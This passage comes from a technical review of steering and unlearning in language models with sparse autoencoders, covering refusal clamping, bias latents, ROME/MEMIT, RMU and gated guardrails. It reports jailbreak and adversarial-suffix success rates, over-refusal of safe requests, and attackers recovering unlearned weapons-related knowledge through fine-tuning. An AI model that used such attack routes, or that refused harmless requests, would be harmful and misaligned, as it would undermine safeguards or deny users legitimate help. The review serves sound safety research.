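| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The edit made the model refuse more safe requests as well as more unsafe ones. On WildGuard, the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe requests was 52 percentage points without the edit, 51 with the system prompt, 50 with the clamp at 10 and 28 with the clamp at 12.

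The system prompt barely reduced accuracy, but it stopped far fewer unsafe WildGuard requests than either clamp and made the model refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest questions. With the prompt, only 29.4% of Crescendo attacks succeeded, but this result is uncertain because 71.2% succeeded in another set of runs, apparently with the same prompt. O'Brien and colleagues see the difference as a sign of how hard it is to rely on a language model as judge.

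Steering without an SAE had similar side effects. O'Brien and colleagues also tried making 64 attention heads attend more strongly to the system prompt. The model then refused 91.6% of unsafe WildGuard requests, about as many as with the clamp at 10, but it also refused 56.4% of safe ones, and its MMLU score fell to 56.3%.

### What caused the loss of accuracy

Reconstruction error cannot explain the damage, because O'Brien and colleagues added that error back. Leaving it out would also have reduced accuracy only slightly, since the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K with unedited reconstructions in place.

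Refusals do not explain the fall in benchmark scores, since the researchers found none among the steered model's answers. On MMLU, the model started choosing C much more often than the other three letters. A model that always chose C would score about 25%, so some of the fall may reflect a habit of picking one letter rather than lost knowledge. GSM8K is not multiple choice, so this habit cannot explain why the score there fell by more than half.

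Accuracy also fell in subjects unrelated to safety. High-school world history had the largest drop of any subject, from 81% to 27%. College mathematics dropped only from 35% to 30%, but the model was already close to chance there, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

To test whether the problem was specific to refusals, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a latent related to Western philosophy. This could lower benchmark accuracy even more than clamping the refusal latent. The model said that the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles were created by "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing", and it answered a question about cancelling a mobile subscription by discussing Kant. In the earlier screening, clamping the philosophy latent to 12 had cut refusals of unsafe requests from 58% to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones from 6% to 30%. The loss of ability therefore does not result simply from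 making the model more cautious.

Other latents and lower strengths did less harm. Clamping the second-best refusal latent to 12 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests to 79.1%, while the model refused 19.5% of safe requests and scored 57.5% on MMLU. But when O'Brien and colleagues clamped both latents to 12, the model refused 90% of safe requests and scored 26.0% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

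Clamping both latents to only 4 cut the success rate of attacks that add a computer-optimised string of characters to a harmful request from 53.8% to 13.0%. The MMLU score fell only to 65.8%, and the GSM8K score rose slightly. But the researchers had optimised the strings against the unedited model, and an attacker who optimised them against the edited model might do better.

They also tried multiplying the main latent's value instead of clamping it, hoping to affect only prompts where the model already detected something unsafe. Multiplying by 100 left MMLU almost unchanged at 67.7%, but raised refusals of safe XSTest questions from 21.6% to 32.8% without increasing refusals of unsafe ones. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU to 1.8%, far below the score from guessing, so the model must mostly have stopped giving usable answers. The SAE evidently assigns the latent a small value on many ordinary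 questions, which becomes harmful when the multiplier is large enough.

### The same test in Llama

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, again using an SAE at layer 6. The table shows the results for the better of two latents. The refusal rates are for WildGuard.

| Clamp | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
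| 1 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

A gentle clamp raised refusals of unsafe prompts by about eight percentage points with few side effects. Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 added only two more points, but the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the maths problems in GSM8K. Its MMLU score fell by just six points. GSM8K may be more sensitive because the model has to write out several steps, and a mistake in one of them can spoil the answer. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU may therefore fail to detect severe damage to the model's performance on longer tasks.

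### Social-bias latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues used additive steering on Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 latents, accuracy on MMLU changed relatively little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a test of questions about biomedical research.

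Other answers did change within this range. Moving a latent for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13% on BBQ, a set of questions that measures nine kinds of social bias. The gender-bias result is the opposite of what the latent's label suggests, perhaps because the label describes the texts that activate the latent rather than the effect of turning it up.

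A similar problem occurred with political questions. A latent for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a latent about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the two issues in related ways. If so, some side effects come from associations the model has learned, and a more accurate SAE would not necessarily remove them.

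Turning up either the neutrality latent or the multiple-perspectives latent tended to lower all nine bias scores. Raising the multiple-perspectives latent from 0 to 5 reduced the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. Raising the neutrality latent may have slightly reduced accuracy. These two stood out among 29 latents tested on many measures, and each score came from only ten sampled answers per question, so the result needs a fresh test.

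Such scores can be hard to interpret. Steering a latent for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic describes as neutral. A model answering at random would also reach 50%, although steady MMLU scores make random answering less likely.

In a small preliminary comparison, written prompts were about as selective as edits to the latents in changing the target answers rather than unrelated ones. All the tests were multiple choice, so they could have missed the kind of damage that GSM8K revealed in Llama.

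### Direction, strength and position

Edits of similar size can do very different amounts of harm. In one experiment, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compares six groups of three latents, each group suppressed with a vector of nearly the same length. Suppressing the group chosen for its connection to the target behaviour produced broken text in 4.2% of outputs, compared with 8.3% to 54.2% for the five unrelated groups. With only 72 outputs per group, small differences mean little, but the largest is too large to dismiss as noise. A random direction, or any one unrelated latent, is therefore a weak standard for judging side effects.

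Side effects can also grow faster than the strength of an edit. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents an SAE whose decoder directions lie mainly in the part of the activation that matters for the model's predictions. One of its measures of side effects is the perplexity ratio, which is the perplexity with an edit divided by the perplexity without one. Doubling the strength from 10 to 20 multiplied this ratio by 1.6 for the new SAE and by 4.3 for a TopK SAE. The comparison is fully fair only if a strength of 10 means an equally large edit for both.

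Side effects also depend on which tokens are edited. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares methods for controlling whether a model answers from its memory or from a document that contradicts it. With the best earlier methods, editing every token instead of only the last token of the prompt made the model's MMLU score collapse and made it write fragments of web addresses. The paper's new method still did little damage when applied to every token. Tests that edit only one token may therefore miss side effects that would appear if the same edit continued throughout a long answer.

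### A clinical edit that changed nothing

An edit can also have no side effects because it has no effect. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct medical mistakes made by Qwen2.5-7B. They gave it 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an emergency in pregnancy. The model caught 65 of the hazards (45%), yet a linear probe on its layer 23 activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.982. They hoped an edit could use this internal signal to improve the model's answers.

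Basu and colleagues trained an SAE at layer 14 and found 3,695 latents whose activity differed between hazardous and harmless cases. They clamped the top 20 to their average values from cases where the model detected a hazard. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and made none of the 65 correct answers wrong. Doubling the clamp values or using random latents gave the same result.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A simpler explanation is that the edit was too weak. They trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens, and it used 1,455 latents per token to rebuild an activation with 3,584 entries. Setting 20 of so many latents to ordinary values may hardly move the activation. It is also odd that nothing changed even with random latents. As they describe it, the edit replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and the reconstruction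 error alone should have altered some answers. A bug in the code that applied the edit would also fit the result.

The internal signal may also overstate how well the model detects danger. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that detected only whether a physician wrote the case would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so wording alone probably carried much of the signal. Many of the 3,695 latents could also reflect writing style, and clamping those would not help the model detect danger.

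The model's original score was also too low, because Basu and colleagues searched its answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice addressed to someone else, such as a care coordinator. A better search raised the measured share of hazards caught from 45% to 73%.

Other methods did change the answers. At its highest strength, a difference-of-means vector between caught and missed hazards corrected 19 of the 79 misses and made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Basu and colleagues tested the vector on the same cases they used to compute it, which probably inflates its results. The counts also leave out false alarms on harmless cases, so a vector that made the model recommend urgent care more often for everyone would score well. In another model, built to pass its computation through labelled medical concepts, switching off hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but made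 25 of 47 correct answers wrong, which was no better than switching off random concepts.

The study is therefore weak evidence that SAE edits cannot correct such mistakes.

### Predicting side effects before an edit

Testing every candidate latent on many benchmarks takes a lot of compute, so Duan tried to predict which latents would have clean effects from information available before any steering. The experiments applied additive steering with a strength of 1 to 300 latents in each of four models, using short Wikipedia passages.

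Duan defines a clean effect by two measures. The first, stability, is high if the edit changes the model's predictions in a consistent way. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the logits on passage *i*, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over *n* passages, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\right|$$

A stability of 1 means that all the changes lie along one line. Changes in opposite directions also count as consistent because of the absolute value. For example, an edit that raises the logit of "yes" by 3 on one passage and lowers it by 1 on another has a stability of 1. Duan also uses a version without the absolute value, which gives this edit a score of 0.

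The second measure, collateral spread, counts how many other latents the edit disturbs at a later layer. If $N_i$ is the number of monitored latents that change by more than 0.05 on passage *i*, then

$$\text{collateral spread} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert_2 + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An edit that disturbs 30 latents and changes the logits by a vector of length 10 has a spread of 3. Dividing by the size of the effect keeps weak edits from looking clean merely because they do little.

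The predictions used four kinds of information:

- how close the latent's decoder direction is to others, and related properties of the SAE's weights
- how often and how strongly the latent is active
- which other latents tend to be active with it
- how much its decoder direction would change the logits if the model applied it directly to them

A linear model combined these predictors, without the latent's strength of activity. In all four language models, it predicted both kinds of side effect better than how often or how strongly the latent was active did. For the number of disturbed latents, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. The linear model failed to predict the absolute version of stability in Gemma, where the correlation was 0.03.

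In a more practical test of whether the predictions help someone choose a latent, Duan ranked latents that the linear model had not seen. Duan then steered on new passages with one group that had favourable predictions and another that had unfavourable ones. Higher stability and lower spread are better.

| Model | Stability, good / bad predictions | Collateral spread, good / bad predictions |
|---|---|---|
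| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 small improved on both stability and spread. In Pythia, the predictions helped choose more stable latents but did not reliably reduce spread. In Llama, they reduced spread by about a quarter but did not improve stability. Gemma's small improvement in spread may partly reflect a difference in effect size between the two groups.

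The low stability in the two larger models is itself a problem. Even the better group in each model averaged only about 0.2, so the same vector changed the predictions in largely different ways from one passage to the next. However, Duan's edits were very weak, and results could differ at the much higher strengths that people use to steer long answers. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2 small, the advantage in stability held but the advantage in spread weakened.

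No single property of a latent was a general predictor of side effects. In GPT-2 small, latents with many similar decoder directions nearby disturbed more later latents (correlation 0.47). In Pythia and Llama, a latent's direct effect on the logits was the best single predictor of this disturbance. Most of the predictive signal remained with a wider SAE for Llama, but using it to choose latents helped less reliably.

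*Look Before You Steer* measures how strong an edit must be to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, latents with many close neighbours tended to need weaker edits (a correlation of −0.55 between crowding and required strength), perhaps because the edit also pushes along related directions that encourage refusal. This overlap could also affect unrelated behaviour, but the study did not measure side effects.

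Duan did not test the edited models on tasks such as MMLU. An edit could disturb many latents without affecting any answer, or ruin a calculation by disturbing a few important ones. The method could narrow down a long list of candidates, but it cannot replace testing the model after the edit.

### Editing only when a classifier calls for it

A simple way to limit side effects is to leave the model unedited for most requests. O'Brien and colleagues clamped Phi-3 Mini's refusal latent to 12 only when a separate classifier labelled the prompt unsafe.

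| | No edit | Always clamped | Clamped if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Safe requests refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

This kept most of the safety gain and removed nearly all the damage. The remaining loss on MMLU presumably comes from questions that the classifier wrongly flagged. But the test favoured the classifier, which came from WildGuard's developers and also judged whether Phi-3 Mini refused WildGuard prompts.

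Once a classifier has flagged a request, the software could return a fixed refusal, which would never fail and would need no SAE. An edit is more useful when the classifier is unsure or wrong, because the model can still answer. That advantage is small with a clamp at 12, since the model would refuse about two thirds of wrongly flagged requests if they resemble other safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on borderline prompts, where a weaker edit might make more sense.

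The SAE can also provide the classifier. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the latents' values over a prompt and compare the result with a pattern that distinguishes harmful prompts from others. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they edit the model's answer by switching off latents that support the harmful answer it has begun to give and strengthening latents that are typically active in refusals. Finding out which latents to switch off requires an extra run of the model without the edit.

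The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, including a version of the refusal-latent method. The last column is the share of outputs that the edit changed on harmless prompts.

| | Harmful answers | Coherent refusals | Broken outputs | MMLU-Pro | Harmless outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Refusal latents, after O'Brien and colleagues | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 6.2% |
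| *REINS*, always on | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| *REINS*, only if flagged | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

Editing activations only on flagged prompts kept nearly all the benefit and almost eliminated the side effects. The refusal-latent method also reduced harmful answers, but the model did not refuse more often. Much of the apparent improvement came from incoherent output, which counting only harmful answers would not have revealed.

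Ding and colleagues used a base model that had not been trained as a chat assistant and rarely refused anything, so the refusal-latent method might do better in a model that already knows how to refuse. Their own method depends on harmful requests resembling those used to set the threshold, and an attacker who gets past the classifier is using the unedited model.

Even an edit switched on at the right time may not fully suppress a behaviour. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that a suppressed behaviour can return even while the edit holds the latents chosen to control it at fixed values.

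## Removing or changing knowledge, compared with editing the weights

Researchers also use SAE edits for unlearning, which means making a model lose specific knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous or the details of one person's life. They have often compared edits made while the model runs with changes to its weights. Weight changes remain when someone copies the model, but an SAE edit works only while the software that applies it is running, and the knowledge stays in the weights.

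### ROME and MEMIT

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It changes one fact by altering one matrix, the second of the two weight matrices in an MLP. This matrix, *W*, receives a vector *k*, called the key, and its output *Wk* goes into the residual stream. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the steps and applies them to a model that is not a transformer. To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the software runs it on a sentence about the tower and records the key $k_*$ at the last token of the tower's name. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Rome". Finally, it adds a matrix Δ to *W* so that the key produces this output:

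$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Here *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and using its inverse keeps the change small for common keys. For any other key *k*, the edit adds the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, multiplied by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

A ROME edit resembles steering with one SAE latent, since one vector detects the subject and another changes the output. But ROME's detector has no threshold below which its output is zero, so a partly similar key receives part of the change.

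The same group extended the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). MEMIT, as they called it, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. If the columns of *K* are the keys and the columns of *M* are the desired outputs, the change to one layer, as given in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), is

$$\Delta = (M - WK)\,K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

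*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) formalises the difference between ROME, which requires the new output to match its target exactly, and MEMIT, which balances the new facts against the old ones. With a single fact, MEMIT's formula moves the output only a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to its target, where $s = k^\top C^{-1}k$. If *s* is 9, the output moves 90% of the way.

ROME and MEMIT store a fact in one direction only. After an edit makes the model say "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple", it may still complete "The CEO of Apple is" with the old name. Both methods also replace facts instead of erasing them, so they are better suited to correcting a fact than to removing a whole subject. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that successive edits increasingly changed other facts and could eventually ruin the model. With MEMIT, the model remained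 usable for more edits than with ROME, but more of the individual edits failed.

### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a whole topic. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) along with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. RMU fine-tunes a few layers to minimise

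$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_{forget} - r\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_{retain} - h_{retain}^{original}\rVert_2^2$$

The first term pushes the model's activations on texts about the topic towards a random vector. The second keeps its activations on other texts close to the original ones. In Li and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU accuracy stayed about the same.

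RMU may hide knowledge more than remove it. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai found in 2024 that deleting a single direction from an RMU model's activations restored a significant part of the lost knowledge. They suggested that the fine-tuned layers work partly by detecting dangerous prompts and adding a large vector that overwhelms the normal activation.

### Clamping biology latents below zero

Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove the same biology knowledge with SAEs in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). They tested chat versions of two small Gemma models, using only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, to exclude lucky guesses.

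With an evolution latent set to zero, the model still gave the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats with more than 99% probability. The researchers therefore clamped latents to negative values on the tokens where they were active. With a large enough clamp, the model got this question wrong in 19 of the 24 orders of the answer choices, about as often as by guessing. For other latents and questions, the number of orders it got wrong ranged from 2 to 24.

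To remove more topics, Farrell and colleagues clamped several latents together, choosing ones that were rarely active on Wikipedia text and often active on papers related to bioweapons. In Gemma-2-2B, clamping 10 latents raised the loss on web text less than clamping 20 or 50. At a similar level of forgetting, the SAE edits caused more mistakes than RMU on unrelated MMLU questions but raised the loss on web text less. The edits evidently preserved the reconstruction error, because weak edits added almost no loss, while inserting unedited reconstructions added 0.89 nats.

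Clamping a latent to a negative value does more than remove its contribution, so it could work by disrupting the model, as RMU may. To test this, the researchers used the same latents to detect when to intervene but clamped randomly chosen ones instead. In Gemma-2-2B this removed much less knowledge and did more damage, so the original latents' directions mattered. In the older Gemma-2B the random latents worked just as well, which suggests that any large disturbance on biology questions would have had the same effect.

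WMDP scores also partly reflect test-taking skill. The longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. Of the 172 questions that Gemma-2B always got right, it still answered 39 correctly in every option order when shown only the answer options. After RMU, Gemma-2B chose A 62% of the time, much as steering made Phi-3 Mini favour C.

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty and colleagues clamped a latent labelled as refusal to −500 whenever a biology latent exceeded a threshold, leaving the biology latents themselves unchanged. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 27.2% on WMDP biology and from 57.1% to 53.5% on four unrelated MMLU subjects. RMU, which edits the weights, left WMDP biology accuracy higher, at 31.5%, but did not lower the MMLU score. The clamping probably worked by disrupting the model's answers, since a strongly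 negative refusal latent has no obvious connection with forgetting biology.

### Dynamic guardrails

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, reduced the side effects by deciding whether to edit a whole text instead of deciding token by token. Like the refusal edits that a classifier switches on, their dynamic SAE guardrails leave most requests alone. They choose about 20 latents whose average squared value is much higher on the texts to forget than on other texts. For an input of *T* tokens, the gate calculates

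$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which any chosen latent is active}}{T}$$

If ρ exceeds a threshold, the software clamps all the chosen latents to a large negative value at every token. The usual threshold is the 95th percentile of ρ on ordinary text, so about 5% of such text would still trigger the edit.

The table shows results for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, again on questions that the model originally answered correctly in every order. Muhamed and colleagues chose the settings that removed the most biology knowledge while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. MT-Bench is a chat test in which a language model rates answers out of 10.

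| | WMDP biology (lower is better) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Clamping without a gate, after Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

The gate accounted for most of the reduction in side effects. Without it, clamps beyond −100 removed the biology knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. Choosing better latents also helped, lowering WMDP accuracy by 8% on average at equal clamp strengths. The MT-Bench score is probably noisy, since an edit that doesn't affect most prompts should not improve the model's writing. RMU did much better in Khoriaty and colleagues' test, so its 50% may be partly due to the settings tried, although the two tests used different questions and versions of the model.

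A harder test aimed to remove the model's knowledge of either news articles or the Harry Potter books while keeping closely related knowledge. The guardrails cut its score on questions about the news articles from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score on related articles fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. For the books, its score fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on related material rose from 35.3 to 37.1. The guardrails reduced word-for-word recall by only 44–45%. RMU barely reduced knowledge of the news articles or the books.

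The guardrails need little data and worked about as well with a fifth of the original texts. Muhamed and colleagues also beat RMU without any example texts, by choosing latents whose labels matched a search for "Biology". But they had to try several thresholds to get that result, so they still needed a way to measure success.

They also simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the WMDP questions through a company's interface. The RMU model soon recovered the knowledge. Accuracy rose slowly when guardrails were applied to an ordinary fine-tuned model, and stayed near 25% for all ten rounds of training when both methods were used together. This protection depends on the company continuing to run the SAE, because someone with the weights could leave it out.

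### Forgetting one person

Privacy requests often cover something narrower than a whole subject such as biology. The TOFU benchmark imitates them by fine-tuning a model on invented authors and then testing whether its knowledge of some of them can be removed. The remaining authors have similar biographies, so latents for the general subject are of little use for separating the two groups.

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that ordinary SAE training is poorly suited to removing specific knowledge, because the loss falls in proportion to the variance an SAE captures, and facts about one author account for very little of it. In a Qwen model, the three main directions of the background activations had about 329 times the variance of the three main directions left in the forget-set activations after removing that background. By this rough measure, capturing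 an extra 0.3% of the background variance lowers the loss as much as capturing everything specific to the forget-set authors.

Their remedy, SCALPEL, adds a training term that rewards similar codes for rewritten versions of the same author's facts and different codes for other texts. In an ordinary SAE, the five best latents for an author contributed about 1.9 times as much on text about that author as on background text, compared with 24.5 times with SCALPEL. Subtracting SCALPEL's latents from the activation balanced forgetting and retained ability much better than using an ordinary SAE, and was competitive with RMU. Zehavi and colleagues keep the reconstruction error because replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction harmed the model's other knowledge before they had removed anything.

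Wider SAEs might also separate one author from another. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) measured selectivity, which is the rise in loss on the authors the model should forget divided by the rise in loss on the other authors.

| Latents | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Llama-3.2-1B |
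|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

They attribute the gains in larger models to cleaner separation between latents. Lower reconstruction error is another possible cause, because they use full replacement and compare the result with the original model. Suppose the edit alone raises the loss by 0.5 on the target authors and 0.1 on the others, a ratio of 5. If inserting the SAE adds 0.3 to both, the ratio falls to 0.8/0.4, or 2. A more accurate SAE would then score better even if its latents were no more specific. In Llama, increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 16,000 improved selectivity even though the most relevant latents overlapped slightly more between the two groups of authors.

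A good gate, which decides when to change the activations, may matter more than the SAE. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) use no SAE in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. A small separate model compares each question with the content to forget, and if the two are similar enough, the method rotates the activation away from that content. In a comparison with 12 weight-editing methods, only theirs forgot the content in all six Llama tests while keeping readable text and nearly all of the model's general ability. A weight-editing method called UNDIAL had a better combined score, 0.64 against 0.58, and equally readable text when the 8-billion-parameter model had to forget 5% of the authors. But UNDIAL forgot almost nothing when the 3-billion-parameter model had to forget 1% of them.

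Turani and colleagues also used the same gate to add an instruction to refuse. The overlap between the model's answers and the true ones was 0.80, compared with 0.50 when they rotated the activation. The rotation therefore adds something beyond the gate, although software that returned a fixed refusal would reveal nothing.

### Using latents to guide weight changes

SAEs can also guide a permanent change to the weights. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) first finds latents that are much more active on dangerous texts than on harmless texts in the same field. It then fine-tunes the model with LoRA so that these latents stay inactive on the dangerous texts. Other loss terms keep activations on harmless texts unchanged and the writing fluent. The finished model runs without an SAE. LoRA, the fine-tuning method used here, also beat SAE edits at adding concepts to free text.

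| | WMDP biology (lower is better) | Ordinary biology | All of MMLU | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| *CRISP* | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| *CRISP* | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

*CRISP*'s main gain over RMU is in ordinary biology, where it lost 1 to 3 percentage points and RMU lost 6.5 to 9. The methods were closer on cybersecurity. Ashuach and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could recover the knowledge. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) is closer to RMU, but replaces RMU's random vector with a target unrelated to the topic, chosen using SAE directions.

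### When a document contradicts the model's memory

An edit can make the model prefer a document in its prompt, rather than change a stored fact. ROME and MEMIT need a new edit for every fact, but one run-time edit could make the model follow any document it receives.

SPARE, a method by Yu Zhao and colleagues, looks for latents whose activity predicts whether the model will answer from the document or from its own memory. It ranks them by mutual information, which is highest if a latent is active exactly when the model follows the document and zero if the latent's activity is unrelated to the choice. Swapping the two outcomes would give latents for the opposite edit. SPARE can select more than 50 latents in one layer.

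*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (September 2026) shows that many of the selected latents are unnecessary. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, some single latents worked better than all the selected ones together. Zhang and colleagues therefore strengthen one candidate at a time and record which five latents rise most in that layer and in each later layer. Latents that many others activate become the "key" latents. They then find the layer whose key latent changes the most answers. They steer in that layer and earlier ones by adding decoder directions at the prompt's last token, using eight latents in total for Gemma-2-9B.

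Both test sets, NQ-Swap and Macnoise, replace the correct answer in a document with a false one. Zhang and colleagues kept the questions on which the model had ignored the document, and counted an edit as successful if it made the model switch to the document's answer. The table gives the success rates for the two sets in that order, separated by a slash.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
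|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.3% / 2.3% | 0% / 2.7% | 0.7% / 2.5% |
| Prompting | 22.8% / 9.8% | 16.0% / 15.5% | 13.7% / 7.5% |
| Target atoms | 61.2% / 47.2% | 24.0% / 38.3% | 31.7% / 14.8% |
| SPARE | 68.8% / 55.7% | 48.8% / 54.3% | 69.5% / 43.0% |
| Key paths | 72.8% / 63.8% | 50.7% / 58.5% | 79.3% / 75.8% |

Key paths beat SPARE by 10 percentage points on average, but over half of that gain comes from Gemma on Macnoise, where SPARE edited the wrong layers. The median gain is 6 points. On questions where the model already followed the document, it still answered 95–99% correctly with key paths, compared with 77–95% with SPARE.

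This is one of the few tasks where SAE edits clearly beat prompting, although the test included only questions on which the normal prompt had failed, which favours the edits. The model also passes the test by repeating a false statement. The edit makes the model rely more on its documents whether or not they are right, so it is useful only if the documents are more reliable than the model's memory.

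### SALVE

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, writes SAE edits permanently into two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The SAE reads the activation just before the final layer, which multiplies entry *j* by a weight $w_{ij}$ to calculate the logit for class *i*. To suppress a latent, Flovik changes the weights to

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha|c_j|)$$

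where $c_j$ is entry *j* of the latent's decoder direction and α sets the strength. A plus sign strengthens the latent instead.

The factor does not depend on the class, so the edit has the same effect as shrinking the activation's entries at run time. The edit can be made in the weights because the final layer is linear and the factors are the same for every image. A clamp cannot be implemented this way, because it depends on the latent's current value. However, the weight edit also affects images on which the latent is inactive, if they use the same entries.

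On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, suppressing the main church latent reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. Suppressing a latent for towers made ResNet-18 worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which are tall columns, but did not affect churches in the same way, because the model could still recognise them by other features. Side effects were larger on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes share more latents.

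The critical suppression threshold, $\alpha_{crit}$, measures how much the classifier relies on a latent for a given image. It is the smallest α at which the correct class's logit, without its constant bias, falls to zero. If $x_j$ is entry *j* of the activation, a simple estimate is

$$\alpha_{crit} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}x_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\,w_{ij}x_j}$$

Suppose two entries contribute 6 and 2 to the logit and have $|c_j|$ values of 0.8 and 0.5. The estimated α at which the logit reaches zero is 8/(4.8 + 1), or 1.38. But the first contribution reaches zero at α = 1.25 and cannot fall further, so the logit actually reaches zero at α = 2. For ResNet-18, the exact threshold was close to the strength at which accuracy on a class fell by half. The match was worse for ViT-B/16, where another class usually overtook the correct one well before the correct class's logit reached zero.

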